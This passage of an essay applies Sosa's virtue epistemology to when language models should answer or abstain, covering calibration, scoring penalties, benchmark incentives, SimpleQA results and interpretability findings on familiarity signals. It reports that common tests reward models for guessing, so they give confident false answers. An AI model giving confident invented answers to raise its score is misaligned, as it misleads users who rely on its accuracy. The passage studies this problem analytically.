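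Schechter worries that aiming at aptness is too self-directed, and so closer to a vice than a virtue. There is something unattractive about an inquirer who cares whether the success will be her own as well as whether she finds the truth. But this objection is hard to apply to a model whose aim comes from its designers' purpose, and users benefit if the model answers only when it is competent to.

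### Calibration and the price of a wrong answer

A performer who has to decide whether to answer needs an estimate of the chance of being right. Estimates are calibrated if they match the actual frequencies. In the statistician A. P. Dawid's version, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Similarly, a calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%.

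Whether 70% is enough depends on the cost of an error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that makes the cost explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

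*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper gives 2, which is an error). If a model is 80% likely to be right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

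Calibration alone doesn't make a model good at choosing when to answer. A model could give every answer about the 321 obscure people a confidence of 15%. It would be calibrated, because about 15% of the answers are right, but its confidence wouldn't distinguish the 34 answers it has stored from its guesses. Another model with the same stored facts might give those 34 a confidence of 100% and its guesses 5%. It would also be calibrated, and with a threshold of 0.75 it would answer those 34 questions and abstain on the rest. The table compares three policies for these questions.

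| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 48 | 273 | 0 | 48 | −771 |
| Answer only from stored facts | 34 | 0 | 287 | 34 | 34 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 321 | 0 | 0 |

If errors cost nothing, answering everything wins, although most of the answers are false. The extra 14 points all come from lucky guesses.

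### Why common tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues generalise this result. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best policy, because some answer always has a chance of being right. A randomly guessed birthday, for example, is right about once in 365 tries. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

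Sosa remarks that a quiz show has no standards of risk of its own, so a contestant who guesses doesn't violate any. Most popular tests of language models are like quiz shows in this respect. Kalai and colleagues examined ten and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which another model grades responses on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair response containing invented facts.

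Guessing also comes partly from the first round of training, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that after this round a model should give false answers about such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

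Later training can teach the model to abstain instead, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, denies that such errors are inevitable. The argument about scoring is meant to explain why they persist anyway. It establishes which policy earns the most points, but it is weaker evidence of how much the pursuit of points has shaped any particular model, since developers also have customers who complain about false answers.

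### How tests and models have changed

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report some change in how models are scored. A recent "net score" subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions, still ranks models mainly by accuracy but also reports their calibration error, which was above 70% for most models. Calibration error needs careful interpretation, because a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

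Kalai and colleagues also tested four of the leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They added a simple check in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. They didn't mention scoring in the questions in one condition, and in another they included the scoring rule, here with a penalty of 1 point for an error.

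| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score under stated penalty, no check | Score under stated penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score under the stated penalty. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have rejected it. At the higher penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions stated the penalty, so they would have done better to abstain every time. Like repeated sampling, though, the check can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

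A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models is better evidence that a model can choose well which questions to answer. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered nearly everything and was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%. The newer GPT-5-mini was right on only 16.0%, but it was wrong on just 20.8% and abstained on the rest, so it was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%. It answered an additional 62% or so of the questions but gained less than 6 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about as accurate, it was right on only about 9% of the additional questions. Its original abstentions were therefore well chosen, though with even a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would still have scored slightly below zero when it abstained.

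Newer models haven't all become more cautious. Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, got 57% on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, the highest accuracy up to then, with a "hallucination rate" of nearly nine in ten. Since the model got more than half the questions right, that rate can't be a share of all its answers. If it covers only the questions the model failed to get right, the model answered somewhat under 40% of all questions falsely and abstained on only about 5%.

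### Signals of familiarity

To abstain at the right times, a model needs an internal signal that differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for such a signal with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into simpler patterns. Some of these patterns indicated whether the model recognised the athlete or film in a question as one it could recall facts about.

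The researchers then artificially strengthened these patterns. Depending on the pattern, the model refused to answer questions about people it had learned about, or made up details about people it hadn't learned about instead of refusing. The researchers had found the patterns in the model before the training that turns it into a chatbot, but the patterns also affected refusals in the chatbot. This suggests that the later training used an existing signal.

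Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. So the model outputs that Michael Jordan plays basketball but refuses to name a sport for Michael Batkin, whom the researchers invented. When they artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model output that Batkin played chess.

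The same error can occur without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

### Is familiarity a cue or a competence?

*Do I Know This Entity?* suggests that such patterns might amount to self-knowledge, but the Karpathy error is a reason for caution. A model can recognise a person without knowing the fact that the question asks for, and second-order competence concerns the particular attempt. For example, a model may know where Astrid Lindgren was born but not where her grandmother was. If it answers both questions because the name is familiar, it isn't judging its chances of getting either one right.

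Still, Diana also relies on cues, such as how large an animal looks. Her competence is a disposition to use these cues so that she mostly takes shots that would hit. Similarly, a familiarity signal could be one part of a model's second-order competence. Whether the model has that competence depends on how well its choices about when to answer match its ability to answer correctly, over a specified range of questions.

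Ordinary tests are poor at measuring whether a model knows when to answer and when to abstain, because models usually know more about people whose names they recognise. A model that answered only when it recognised a name would therefore make the right choice on most questions about famous or obscure people. The informative questions are those it can't answer about familiar people and those it can answer about unfamiliar ones.

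A researcher could use invented authors to separate familiarity with a subject from knowledge of the answer. She would train a model on many pages about one group of authors, none of which mention their birthplaces. For a second group, the text would give each author's birthplace in several wordings and almost nothing else. She would then ask the model where each author was born. A model whose decision to answer depends on familiarity would tend to answer about the first group and abstain on the second, while one with second-order competence would do the reverse. She would also need to check that the model could state the second group's birthplaces when told to make its best guess, since otherwise it might be right to abstain.

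The researcher would still have to find out whether the signal guides the decision to answer or helps to produce the answer itself. The steering experiments establish that the signal affects what the model does, as it must if it guides the decision. But *Do I Know This Entity?* also found that the patterns disrupt the attention that normally carries facts about a subject to the end of the prompt. Strengthening one of them might therefore make the model refuse because it can no longer retrieve the fact, much as a blindfold would stop Diana from shooting without improving her judgement. To separate the two effects, the researcher could check whether the correct answer is still present in the model's internal numbers when it refuses. A signal could also have both roles, as Diana's eyesight does when she chooses a shot and then aims it.

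Finally, an answer can be likely to be true without being likely to be apt. The model that goes by the sound of a name was right about 92 out of 100 people in a dictionary of Scandinavian writers. With a threshold of 0.9, it would maximise its score by answering "Sweden" every time. By Sosa's standard, it should do so only if that heuristic is a competence, which is doubtful. Penalties for error can't enforce Sosa's standard, because they depend only on whether the answer is true. Testing whether a model meets it would mean comparing how readily the model gives recalled answers and heuristic ones that are right equally often. If it gives both equally readily, its signal tracks the chance of being right, as James's aim requires, but not the source of the success, which Sosa's aim requires it to track.
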